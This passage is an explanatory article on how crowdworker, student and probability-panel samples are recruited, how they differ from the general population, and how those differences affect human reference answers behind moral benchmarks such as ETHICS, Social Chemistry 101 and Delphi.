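# Crowdworker samples and representative population samples as human references for model values

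## What a human reference sample is and how its members are recruited

A human reference sample is a group of people whose answers to moral or political questions researchers compare with a language model's answers. The comparison yields an agreement score, a number that measures how close the two sets of answers are. Researchers use these scores to support claims that a model shares human values, or the values of some country or group. Most people in these samples come from paid online platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, or from university student pools. A few studies use surveys of randomly selected people.

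Suppose that a model judges it acceptable for a father to read his teenage daughter's messages because he fears that someone is bullying her. One researcher asks 1,000 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through a website) about the same case, and 68% call the act acceptable. Another asks 1,000 US adults, picked at random from a list of home addresses, and 60% call it acceptable. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about four points only one time in twenty, so the eight-point gap probably has some other cause. Both groups answered the same question, but they were recruited differently, which may explain the gap.

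Age by itself could produce the gap. In an invented example, 75% of adults under 40 accept the act and 50% of older adults do. If 72% of the crowdworkers and 40% of US adults are under 40, then 68% of the crowdworkers and 60% of US adults will accept it. The two surveys can therefore disagree even if every respondent answers accurately, because they describe different people.

### Who is on the list, and who answers

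The target population is the set of people a claim is about. The US polling organisation Pew Research Center runs a standing group of survey takers called the American Trends Panel. Its *Methodology* (2026) defines the panel's target population as "noninstitutionalized persons ages 18 and older living in the United States", which excludes prisoners, for example. A claim about "human values" has a much larger target population, presumably everyone alive.

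To draw people at random, an organiser needs a list to draw from, called the sampling frame. Pew uses the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses. A frame's coverage is the share of the target population it includes, and estimates for the postal file range from 90% to 98%. People missing from the frame cannot enter the sample. A probability sample is one drawn at random from a list of nearly everyone, with each person's chance of being invited known.

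No comparable list of email addresses exists. Such a list would also be hard to use, because one person can have several addresses and several people can share one, as Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010) note in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). Companies that recruit online therefore often recruit volunteers without using a sampling frame. In *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) suggested calling the resulting problem "exclusion bias". They considered "coverage" too mild a word because most of the target population has no chance of entering the sample.

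People's own decisions create two further problems. Nonresponse occurs when someone the organiser picked does not answer, and self-selection occurs when people volunteer. The organiser can count nonresponse because she knows whom she asked, but she usually cannot tell how many potential volunteers saw the offer and ignored it. Baker and colleagues' 2010 report describes a rare exception, a panel that the political scientists Alvarez, Sherman and Van Beselaere built in the early 2000s. Their banner advertisement appeared more than 17 million times, drew 53,285 clicks and produced 3,431 members, or about one for every 5,000 displays. They also recruited through a tick-box on other websites' registration forms, but did not know how many people had seen the box and left it unticked.

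Random selection does not entirely remove self-selection, because the person at the chosen address still has to agree to take part. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* notes that the organiser knows the chance of selecting each address or telephone number, but not the chance that the person reached will join or keep answering.

### How a person comes to answer

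Mechanical Turk was Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. It opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), but the benchmarks built with it still contain its workers' answers. Anyone aged 18 or over could register, browse the jobs and accept one, so each study's sample consisted of people who had chosen both the site and the job. The buyer, or "requester", set the pay and the time limit. Requesters paid only for work they accepted and could restrict a job to what Amazon called Master Workers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). According to Purdue Learning Lab's guide to posting studies, *MTurk and Prolific*, the lab used to pay ten cents a minute. The guide recommends allowing three to four times the expected length. Amazon's documentation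 put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but that figure does not come from a recent count.

Prolific, founded in 2014, says it recruits mainly through word of mouth and social media. Most newcomers join a waitlist. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* explains that invitations depend on which demographic groups and kinds of expertise researchers currently want, so some people wait hours and others months. Once invited, people verify an email address, a phone number and an identity document, take a practice study and fill in a long personal profile. They can then choose from the studies Prolific shows them on a web page. Researchers can filter participants by their profile answers beforehand and must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour. Membership is open to adults in most countries of the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, so most of the world's population cannot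 join.

Student pools work in much the same way. The psychologist David Sears found that 75% of the articles published in three leading social psychology journals in 1980 relied solely on undergraduates, and that 53% used students recruited directly from psychology classes. Baker and colleagues, who recount his survey in a 2013 report, list the steps by which a student joins a sample: she chooses a college, enrols in a particular course, volunteers for an experiment and turns up. Each step filters people, so a student pool may not represent even students in general.

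Commercial online panels are standing pools of volunteers, often hundreds of thousands or millions of them, from which a company supplies respondents for many different surveys. Together with crowdworkers they make up most of what survey researchers call opt-in samples, that is, samples of people who signed themselves up. The usual route has five steps:

1. The person sees an offer, perhaps in a banner or search advertisement, on a site that gives reward points for purchases, or beside a tick-box while registering for something else.
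2. She signs up and confirms by responding to an email.
3. She completes a profile with her age, sex, education and much else.
4. The company picks members whose profiles suit a particular study and emails them a link.
5. She answers, and collects cash, points or an entry in a prize draw.

In a quota sample, the recruiting company admits people until the sample's mix of age, sex, race or similar traits matches the population's.

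Some companies use "river sampling", in which they recruit people on other websites, ask a few qualifying questions and send each person to whichever survey still needs respondents. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at AAPOR's annual conference, the US pollster Langer (2026) describes a program that asks whether a visitor drinks beer, then whether she chews gum, then whether she is registered to vote. Beer drinkers go to a survey about beer and gum chewers to one about gum, so the political survey gets only voters who do neither. A researcher who buys the political sample would generally be unable to find this out. Langer also reports that one supplier said it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to mean a banner advertisement on social media.

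The "representative sample" that Prolific sells is a quota sample as well. In the standard version, five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes make 50 subgroups. Prolific gives each subgroup one place, allocates the rest in proportion to census figures, and fills the places mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. In the smallest permitted sample, which has 300 people, the guaranteed places make up a sixth of the total. If places remain empty after 48 hours, the researcher may drop the age requirement for them.

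Pew Research Center emphasises that people cannot nominate themselves for its American Trends Panel. Pew draws households at random from the postal file and mails each a letter with a small payment inside. It asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, which stops the keenest member of the household from volunteering. If that person agrees to join, Pew can later select them for individual surveys. For the August 2026 survey, it invited 5,602 panel members, sent email and text reminders, and offered between $5 and $20, depending on how hard a person's group is to reach. Of the 5,166 who answered, 169 did so by telephone. Many people decline during recruitment or later, and the survey's cumulative response rate, counted from the first recruitment letter, was 3%.

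A standing group recruited in this way is a probability panel, and the United States has several. Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026) describes address-based recruitment for its KnowledgePanel. The research institute NORC runs another panel, AmeriSpeak, for which staff also list homes in person to fill gaps in the postal records. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview* estimates that the resulting sampling frame covers over 97% of US households.

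### What "representative" can mean

The word has no agreed definition. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, go back to the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who in 1979 found six uses of it, from "a miniature of the population" to simple praise for one's own data. For reference samples, three meanings need separating:

- random selection: the organiser drew people by chance from a list that covers nearly everyone;
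- matching shares: the sample has the same proportions of women, young adults, Black adults and so on as the population;
- accurate answers: the percentages the survey reports are close to those a survey of the whole population would find.

Prolific calls a sample representative when demographic groups make up the same shares of it as of the population. According to the company's help page, everyone in the sample is a Prolific user, and the matching does not yet cover education or socio-economic status. Its "sample accuracy" figure measures how many matching requirements the recruits meet, not how accurate their answers are. In the company's example, each of 1,000 people has three requirements (age, sex and ethnicity), for a total of 3,000. The recruits meet 2,880 of these, so the sample accuracy is 96%.

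Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, based on a study run in 2021, shows how far apart these meanings can be. Three suppliers of opt-in samples, whose members were not selected at random, each provided about 5,000 US adults. All three filled the same quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew then weighted the results, counting some respondents more and others less to bring the samples closer to the population. The shares on the quota traits were about as good as such samples get, but the samples still overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points on average, and the share receiving Social Security by 15.

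Quotas fail in this way because they set how many people of each kind enter the sample, but not which people. In the 1948 US presidential election, the three leading pollsters all used quotas and all predicted the wrong winner. Mosteller and colleagues reviewed the polls and found that interviewers, free to choose within their quotas, had picked somewhat more educated and better-off people, which biased the samples against Truman. The statistician Jerzy Neyman had described the general problem in 1934, when he commented on an Italian sample chosen to match the country on seven traits. The sample matched on those traits but often matched poorly on others. In the example of the father and his daughter's messages, a quota for age would close the eight-point gap if age were its only cause, but some of the gap would remain if crowdworkers under 40 were also more permissive than other people under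 40.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. In the same Pew study, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on some questions, such as approval of the president. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the general rule that a sample can be representative for one trait but not for another.

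Survey researchers disagree about how much weight to give random selection. The 2010 task force advised against claims of "representativeness" for volunteer online panels, and one member, Doug Rivers of Stanford University, had his name removed from the report because he rejected its conclusions. Defenders of opt-in samples argue that valid inference is possible when the organiser matches or adjusts for the right traits. That is correct in theory, but the organiser has to know which traits those are, and for moral questions it is hard to check whether the choice was right. Pew could discover the food-stamp error because government figures were available for comparison, but there is no official record of how many Americans think a father may read his daughter's messages.

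### Level, order and effect

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to say about the model. The table extends the invented case to three versions of the act. The model's figure is the share of runs, out of many, in which it answers that the act is acceptable.

| The father reads the messages... | Crowdworkers | Randomly selected adults | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| because he fears bullying | 68% | 60% | 67% |
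| because he fears bullying, after promising not to look | 48% | 40% | 46% |
| out of curiosity | 25% | 17% | 22% |

A claim about level concerns how many people hold a view. Here the model is within three points of the crowdworkers on every row and five to seven points away from the randomly selected adults. A researcher with only the crowdworker sample would report that the model closely matches human opinion, which would be an overstatement if she meant US adults. Level claims need the most from a sample, because the respondents have to resemble the target population on the question being asked. The researcher also has to say which population she means.

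Some coarser scores only check whether the model's single verdict matches the majority's. Samples at 68% and 60% then give the same result, but the same eight-point gap would reverse the result if the samples stood at 54% and 46%.

A claim about order is a claim that the model ranks acts from more to less acceptable as people do. All three columns of the table rank the acts identically. A sample that is too permissive can still support such a claim if its error is roughly the same for every act, or smaller than the gap between one act and the next. Subtracting eight points from every crowdworker figure also leaves the correlation with the model's figures unchanged, so a high correlation is evidence about order and relative spacing but is compatible with a large error in level. The ranking becomes unreliable when the sample's slant varies by topic, for example if crowdworkers were 8 points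 more permissive than other adults about privacy and 30 points more permissive about religious offences.

An effect is the difference in answers between two versions of a question or scenario. The broken promise lowers acceptance by 20 points in both human samples and by 21 in the model, so on this evidence the model responds to the promise much as people do. To measure an effect, a researcher can assign respondents at random to one version or the other. Both groups then share the sample's peculiarities, and a bias that shifts both groups' answers equally doesn't change the difference between them. Random assignment happens after recruitment and is separate from random selection, so a study on Mechanical Turk could assign respondents at random without having selected them at random.

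This cancelling happens only if the people missing from the sample would have reacted to the change about as strongly as the people in it. Suppose the promise lowers acceptance by 10 points among adults under 40 and by 30 among older adults. With the age mix assumed earlier, acceptance would drop by about 16 points among the crowdworkers and 22 among US adults. A model whose acceptance dropped by 16 points would then match the crowdworkers but react less strongly than US adults.

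## The samples behind well-known moral and value benchmarks

A moral benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases that researchers use to score a model against human answers. Those answers usually come from people who signed up for paid tasks, or from an earlier study that used the same questions. OpinionQA is an exception, since it draws on Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Some papers describe their respondents in detail, while others give little more than the platform's name.

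### Answers from Mechanical Turk

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday moral intuition. In the everyday part, a model reads a scenario and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as she did. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios in spring 2020, and other workers labelled them. The team collected data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The team also took about 11,000 longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used Reddit users' votes as the labels.

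In the datasheet, a standard form on which researchers record how they made a dataset, the team reported that the dataset does not identify subpopulations, for example by age or gender. For the well-being items, workers ranked events from the perspective of "a typical person from the US", so those labels are partly guesses about other people rather than the workers' own opinions.

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) described their workers much more fully in *Social Chemistry 101*. The workers read one-sentence situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". In total, 137 people worked on the collection of 292,000 rules, an average of more than 2,100 rules per person. Of the workers, 55% were women, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The stated aim was to study English-speaking cultures in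 North America, which is narrower than "shared human values" but still broad for a sample of 137 people.

Each rule also has a figure for how many people agree with it, from under 1% to over 90%. The figure is a worker's guess about what other people think, not a poll result. Several workers rated a subset of the rules, and a single worker rated each of the others.

For 400 rules, the team collected ratings from 50 workers each and checked whether the ratings varied with the workers' background. Women, city dwellers, more educated workers, people in larger households and people in Democratic-leaning states gave slightly higher estimates of agreement. Age and social class made no significant difference. Only education was associated with differences in how good or bad workers rated the act, but they had little room to differ because they were told to transcribe the rule's own judgment. A different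 mix of workers would therefore have changed some answers slightly, but the test cannot show how people unlike these workers would have answered. Other researchers could not easily repeat the test, since the public dataset omits the workers' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relied on gender, age and income figures requested from the dataset's creators.

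*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that judges everyday acts. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır list five sources for the Norm Bank, including ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101, and note that all five used crowdworkers. They found little information about the workers for ETHICS and Scruples except that they used Mechanical Turk. Where the source papers reported demographics, the workers resembled US Mechanical Turk workers in general.

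*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, objected that the project had called itself diverse without giving evidence about its annotators' ages, genders or backgrounds. It added that a demographically varied group might still hold similar moral views. Forbes and colleagues had published demographics for one of Delphi's five sources, but those workers were 89% white and almost all long-term US residents, which supports the critique more than it supports Delphi.

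Fraser and colleagues also tested whether Delphi's answers resembled those of its annotators. They adapted standard moral questionnaires and predicted that the model would answer much as young, English-speaking North Americans do. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above community and religious duty, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, which broadly fits the prediction. The result suggests a resemblance, but the annotators never took the questionnaires, and Delphi was built on a language model already trained on a large body of other text.

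Later projects kept much of this approach. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), 186 Mechanical Turk workers wrote moral rules about chatbot replies, with three workers per exchange, and the paper reports their political leanings. *NormBank* (2023) used workers in the United States who had completed at least 100 jobs and had at least 98% of their work accepted. This kind of filter favours people who are good at satisfying requesters. *EgoNormia* (2025), which tests models on social norms in video clips, used 90 annotators, all in the United States.

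Studies that compare cultures may still recruit most of their participants in one country. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) used 88 annotators to represent the United States, India, Iran and China. About 78% of the Indian group and 88% of the Iranian group lived in the United States, as did half of the ten people in the Chinese group. A model that matches this study's "Iranian" answers therefore reflects the views of a handful of people, most of them living in the United States.

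### Keeping only the items on which annotators agree

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut items, so they discarded those on which their workers disagreed. For justice, duty and everyday morality, five workers relabelled each example, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. For virtue, all three workers had to agree. A Reddit post needed at least 100 votes, with 95% or more on the same side. The team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts.

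This kind of filtering gives the annotators a second influence on the benchmark. Besides supplying the answers, they decide which questions have a settled answer at all. Suppose that a share $p$ of some group gives one answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest give the other. If five people drawn at random from that group answer independently, the chance that at least four of them agree is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + (1-p)^5 + 5(1-p)^4p.$$

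If 90% of crowdworkers but only 60% of US adults thought it acceptable to miss a cousin's religious wedding for a holiday, the item would survive the filter about 92% of the time with crowdworkers as annotators, almost always with the label "acceptable". With randomly selected adults as annotators, it would survive 42% of the time. Under the "acceptable" label, a model that objected to missing the wedding would lose a point for an answer that 40% of adults share. The filter could also remove items on which US adults largely agree. If 90% of adults agreed about some other act but crowdworkers were split 55 to 45, an item annotated by crowdworkers would be removed about 61% of the time.

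A five-person filter is also loose. By the same formula, a question that divides the annotator pool exactly in half still passes 37.5% of the time, because at least four of five people will often agree by chance. Some "consensus" labels may therefore reflect which annotators happened to be chosen. The Reddit rule is much stricter, since an evenly divided group would almost never produce 95 matching votes out of 100.

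Hendrycks and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers from India relabel each short everyday scenario in the test data. The majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than from culture. This is good evidence that the surviving labels are not peculiar to workers in three rich English-speaking countries. But the Indian workers saw only items that had already passed the first filter, so the check cannot show which discarded items or other questions they would have considered settled.

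A high score on ETHICS therefore supports the claim that a model recognises what these annotators found obvious. It is weak evidence about contested questions, where the choice of sample matters most, because the filter was designed to remove them. The team set aside about 1,000 Reddit cases with nearly even votes, but these have no right answer and only test whether a model can spot disagreement. The main labels also can't show how common each view was, because they don't record the share of people who held it.

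### Borrowed ratings and small surveys

Researchers who study contested dilemmas need average ratings, or the share of people who chose each option. Many take them from published psychology studies.

In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray (2023) compared the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings and found a correlation of about .95. This is probably the best-known result of its kind. The human ratings came from earlier studies, so the participants were whoever several other research teams happened to recruit. The paper claimed only that models might stand in for participants on some topics and tasks, and at some stages of research.

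The .95 correlation is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 ordered these scenarios much as the participants did, but much weaker evidence that its ratings were as high or low as theirs. Averages also hide disagreement, because a scenario that everyone rates 4 on a seven-point scale has the same average as one that half the participants rate 1 and half rate 7.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models' answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale with those of 282 people from a 2018 study by Kahane and colleagues. Of these people, 178 were women, the average age was 39, and 80% had attended college or other higher education. The scale has nine statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Five measure "impartial beneficence", the view that one should help everyone equally, even when it requires personal sacrifice, and four measure "instrumental harm", the willingness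 to hurt some people for a greater good. The human sample averaged 3.65 on beneficence and 3.31 on harm.

Most of the models differed clearly from the 282 people. GPT-4, for example, averaged 2.04 on instrumental harm. Marraffini and colleagues describe such gaps in their main text as differences from "the general population", but they warn in their limitations section against treating the 282 people as representative of humanity. They also cite a much larger study, in which 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries averaged 3.88 and 3.38.

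The two human samples differ by 0.23 points on beneficence and 0.07 on harm, so the choice of sample is unlikely to explain GPT-4's gap of more than a point. The choice matters more for models closer to the human averages. Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, for example, scored 4.21 on beneficence, 0.56 above the English-speaking sample and 0.33 above the Latin American one.

The benchmark also contains 90 new statements, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts on utilitarianism reviewed. No human sample has rated them, so they can test whether a model answers similar statements consistently, but not whether people would agree with its answers.

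Researchers can use an effect from earlier human experiments as a reference, as well as a set of human ratings. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that models accepted direct harm for the greater good more readily in group discussion than alone. They compared this shift with the one found in earlier experiments on human groups. The comparison is sound only if the people in those experiments responded to group discussion as people typically do.

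For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran their own survey to compare 22 models with 132 unpaid volunteers. They wrote variations on moral dilemmas, for example by making the person at risk a relative instead of a stranger. Of the volunteers, 71% were aged 18 to 34, 86% had a European cultural background, and three came from North America. Sauter and Schirmer do not explain in their description of the survey how they recruited the volunteers. They call the sample WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and advise caution in applying the results to other cultures.

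Each item also received few answers. The survey had 20 dilemmas, each in four versions, and each volunteer saw one version of each dilemma, so each version received about 33 answers. A dilemma counted as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of volunteers chose to break the moral rule. With 33 answers, a dilemma that splits people evenly would fall outside that range about three times in ten. Some of the measured disagreement between models and people is therefore probably sampling noise.

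The results for effects are more reliable because they combine all 20 dilemmas. The volunteers became more willing to break a rule when the person at risk was close to them (by 12 percentage points), when the text described suffering vividly (by 10 or 11) and when it spelled out the benefits (by 8). Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, and the paper presents this as a difference between models and people. But each version received only about 660 answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between two versions. The evidence that these volunteers reacted to all three changes is fairly strong, but the order of the effects by size is less certain, even for young Europeans.

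The table sets out the human answers behind the main fixed sets of questions.

| Benchmark or study | Who answered | Number of people | Reported make-up | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Mechanical Turk workers; Reddit voters | Not reported | English speakers in the US, Canada and Britain (workers) | 3 to 7 relabellers; at least 100 Reddit votes |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Mechanical Turk workers | 137 | 55% women, 89% white, 94% with ten or more years in the US | 50 for 400 rules; usually far fewer for the rest |
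| Commonsense Norm Bank | Crowdworkers from five earlier datasets | No overall figure | Varies by source | Varies by source |
| *The Moral Integrity Corpus* | Mechanical Turk workers | 186 | Political leaning | 3 per exchange |
| Greatest Good Benchmark | Participants in a 2018 psychology study | 282 | 63% women, average age 39, 80% with higher education | 282 for nine statements; none for the 90 new ones |
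| Context sensitivity study | Unpaid volunteers | 132 | 71% aged 18 to 34, 86% European | About 33 per version |

### Larger and more deliberate samples

Developers also use human answers in training. They pay people to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that these workers' judgments become the "human preferences" a model learns from, though managers or clients often decide which values to prioritise. Two recent projects chose their participants more carefully than most.

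Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific for the PRISM dataset. Participants talked with language models, rated the replies and filled in a survey about themselves. The dataset links each person's ratings to their survey answers, so other researchers can compare ratings across groups, which the public version of Social Chemistry 101 does not allow. PRISM also includes US and UK subsets that match census figures on some demographic traits.

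The study behind Meta's Community Alignment project surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov, with samples meant to reflect each country's population.

Both projects still used opt-in samples, because PRISM's participants had already joined Prolific and YouGov's had already joined its panel. Quotas can match a sample's demographics to the census, but its members are still volunteers.

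Only PRISM's US and UK subsets have even this matching. If its participants were spread evenly across countries, there would be just 20 per country. Meta's study averaged about 3,000 people per country, enough to bring the chance error on a simple percentage below two points. Recruiting more volunteers would reduce that error further but would not correct for any differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

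## How crowdworkers and students differ from the general population

US crowdworkers are, on average, younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than US adults as a whole. Students who take part in experiments are younger still. Most measurements of these differences come from Mechanical Turk, though newer figures exist for Prolific.

### Measured profiles

In *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) surveyed 551 Mechanical Turk workers in February and March 2010. They paid 50 cents for about ten minutes and admitted only adults in the United States with at least 95% of their earlier work accepted. They compared these workers with the 2008 national probability samples from the government's Current Population Survey and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of political attitudes.

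The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, which measures what Americans think about the moral status of AI, provides a more recent profile of Prolific participants. In November and December 2024 the institute surveyed 1,510 US adults through Prolific's "representative sample" option and 1,099 through Ipsos and other commercial panels. The second group was a quota sample of volunteers rather than a sample from Ipsos' randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. Its quotas covered education and income as well as age, sex, region and race, so it resembles US adults on more traits than the Prolific sample does.

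| Trait | Mechanical Turk, 2010 | US adults, 2008 | Prolific, late 2024 | Ipsos quota sample, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 on average | 46 on average | 37% aged 55 or over | 39% aged 55 or over |
| Education | 14.9 years on average | 13.2 years on average | 51% with a bachelor's degree or more | 39% with a bachelor's degree or more |
| Income | median $45,000 | median $55,000 | 58% below $50,000 | 25% below $50,000 |
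| Black | 4% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 14% | 8% | 18% |
| No religion, including atheists and agnostics | 42% | 27% | 36% | 22% |
| Ideology (higher is more conservative) | 3.4 on a 7-point scale | 4.2 on a 7-point scale | 2.8 on a 5-point scale | 3.1 on a 5-point scale |

Prolific's quotas brought age and the share of Black adults close to the census figures, but other gaps remained. Fewer than 1% of the Prolific sample had left school without a diploma, compared with 10% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific users had more degrees but much less money, and a quota for education alone would not correct this unusual combination.

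Mechanical Turk's workforce had aged a little by the end of the 2010s, to an average of just over 36, but it still differed greatly from the US population. In a comparison published in 2019, 70% of the 446 US workers were under 40 and 4% were 60 or older, while each of those age groups made up about a third of the ANES sample. About 65% of the workers had a college degree, compared with 27% of the ANES sample, and 39% called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with 13%. Levay, Freese and Druckman had reported a similar pattern in 2016.

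The workers were also much more liberal than the general population. In the 2019 comparison, 56% of workers placed themselves on the liberal side and 22% on the conservative side, while the ANES sample split evenly, at 36% each. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the workers by more than two to one. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (Morris, 2026) uses Pew figures of 47% Democratic and 43% Republican for the country as a whole. The Pew figures include independents who lean towards a party, so they are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

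If a moral benchmark used 100 annotators like those 446 workers, about four would be aged 60 or over, compared with about 33 in a random sample of 100 US adults. Four people are too few to show what older Americans think, and their answers would barely change the average.

### Moral and political attitudes

Crowdworkers lean liberal, but in the 2010 survey they were to the left of the public on only some questions. Sixteen per cent of the workers supported a constitutional amendment banning gay marriage, against 31% of an online panel that the ANES recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. On universal health care the workers nearly matched the face-to-face ANES sample (48% in favour against 51%). But they were less likely than that sample to favour a route to citizenship for immigrants living in the country illegally (38% against 49%) or a prescription drug benefit for older people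 (64% against 80%).

Berinsky and colleagues suggest that the workers' youth, or the intervening debate over President Obama's health reforms, might explain the drug-benefit result. Shifting every answer a few points to the right to correct for the workers' ideology would have made the immigration and drug-benefit estimates worse. Because the slant varies by topic, it affects how topics rank against each other as well as the level of support measured for each.

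Berinsky and colleagues judged the differences between the workers and the national surveys "substantively small" overall. That is a reasonable description of many of the demographic gaps, and perhaps of all the gaps if the purpose is to run an experiment. But it understates the gaps if the purpose is to estimate the level of support for a policy in the population. A model that matched the workers exactly on the drug benefit would be 17 points away from the ANES sample.

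Results on more personal moral questions are consistent with the result on gay marriage. The workers in the 2019 comparison were less opposed to abortion than members of commercial opt-in panels, and they expressed less prejudice towards minorities than the ANES sample did. About 59% of the workers believed in God, compared with 80% of the commercial panel members who had passed a basic attention and language check.

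Religious people and conservatives tend to give more weight to authority and purity, the concerns behind many objections to disobedience, blasphemy and unconventional sex. A sample with too few of both groups will probably understate how many US adults object to an act on those grounds. The error would vary by act, and the figures for religion and ideology are not enough to calculate it.

### Differences that demographic questions miss

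Many quotas leave out religion and party, but researchers can still ask participants about both. Prolific lets a researcher match a US sample on political affiliation, but only in place of ethnicity. Other differences are harder to detect, because people who give the same answers to the background questions may still hold different values.

In 2015, Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner compared liberals and conservatives on Mechanical Turk with those in two national samples, one surveyed online and the other face to face. Liberals and conservatives differed in personality and values in much the same way in all three samples, which is good evidence that Mechanical Turk can be used to study how values relate to ideology. However, liberals on Mechanical Turk held more typically liberal values than liberals in the national samples. A quota matching the national share of liberals would therefore still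 have produced a sample somewhat to the left of the country.

The 2024 comparison is a more direct test on a moral subject. Prolific respondents expressed less moral concern for AI than the Ipsos sample, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. They also knew the technology better, with 64% having held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%. This familiarity, together with the differences in income and politics, may have produced the gap in moral concern.

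*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* tests that explanation with a method called Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two averages into two parts:

$$\bar y_I-\bar y_P=\sum_k b_k(\bar x_{I,k}-\bar x_{P,k})+u.$$

Here $\bar y_I$ and $\bar y_P$ are the average answers in the Ipsos and Prolific samples, $\bar x_{I,k}$ and $\bar x_{P,k}$ are the averages of background trait $k$, and $b_k$ is how strongly that trait is associated with the answers. The sum is the gap expected from the samples' differences in the measured traits, and $u$ is the part of the gap that those traits don't explain.

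Average moral concern was 2.94 in the Ipsos sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample, a gap of 0.43. Age, sex, income, politics, experience with AI and the other traits in the model accounted for 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 points. On attitudes to the treatment of sentient AIs, the Prolific respondents scored lower than the Ipsos sample, although the model predicted from their traits that they would score higher.

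This is strong evidence that two samples can disagree for reasons the usual background questions do not capture, but weaker evidence that the Prolific sample was the one in error. Both groups were volunteers, and some of the unexplained gap may come from peculiarities of the Ipsos panels or careless answers in either group.

Levay and colleagues found a more encouraging result for Mechanical Turk, where a modest set of easily measured traits accounted for much of the difference in political attitudes between workers and the ANES sample. The two results are compatible. Party, religion and age are closely tied to Americans' views on familiar political disputes, but they may be weak predictors of how someone responds to a new moral question, such as what people owe to a sentient machine. Whether weighting can remove such gaps therefore depends partly on the question being asked.

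Joining a platform may itself select for traits that affect people's answers. Someone who distrusts websites, rarely goes online or sees no point in small paid tasks is less likely to complete Prolific's sign-up checks, whatever their age and education. If people who trust websites also tend to be more relaxed about privacy, Prolific members might judge the father who reads his daughter's messages more leniently than other people of the same age and education. Pew Research Center adjusts for some traits of this kind by weighting its American Trends Panel on volunteering and frequency of internet use, as well as on religion and party.

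Hidden differences can bias a sample in the opposite direction from visible ones. In work described by the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, Valentino, Zhirkov, Hillygus and Guay used the online and face-to-face versions of the 2012 and 2016 ANES and found that people most open to new experiences may be underrepresented in online surveys. Openness is associated with liberal policy positions, so underrepresenting these people would make an online panel look too conservative. Those online surveys used professional panels, and crowdworkers may differ, but the finding is a reason not to assume that any bias left after matching is liberal.

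Claims of representativeness usually cover only demographic traits. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Prolific participants for metaphors that describe AI. They called the sample nationally representative because its gender, ethnicity, education and age were within half a percentage point of the national figures every month. This close match includes education, which Prolific's own representative-sample option leaves out. But the study was about AI, and in the 2024 comparison Prolific users were more than twice as likely as the Ipsos sample to have talked with an AI.

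### "Better than students"

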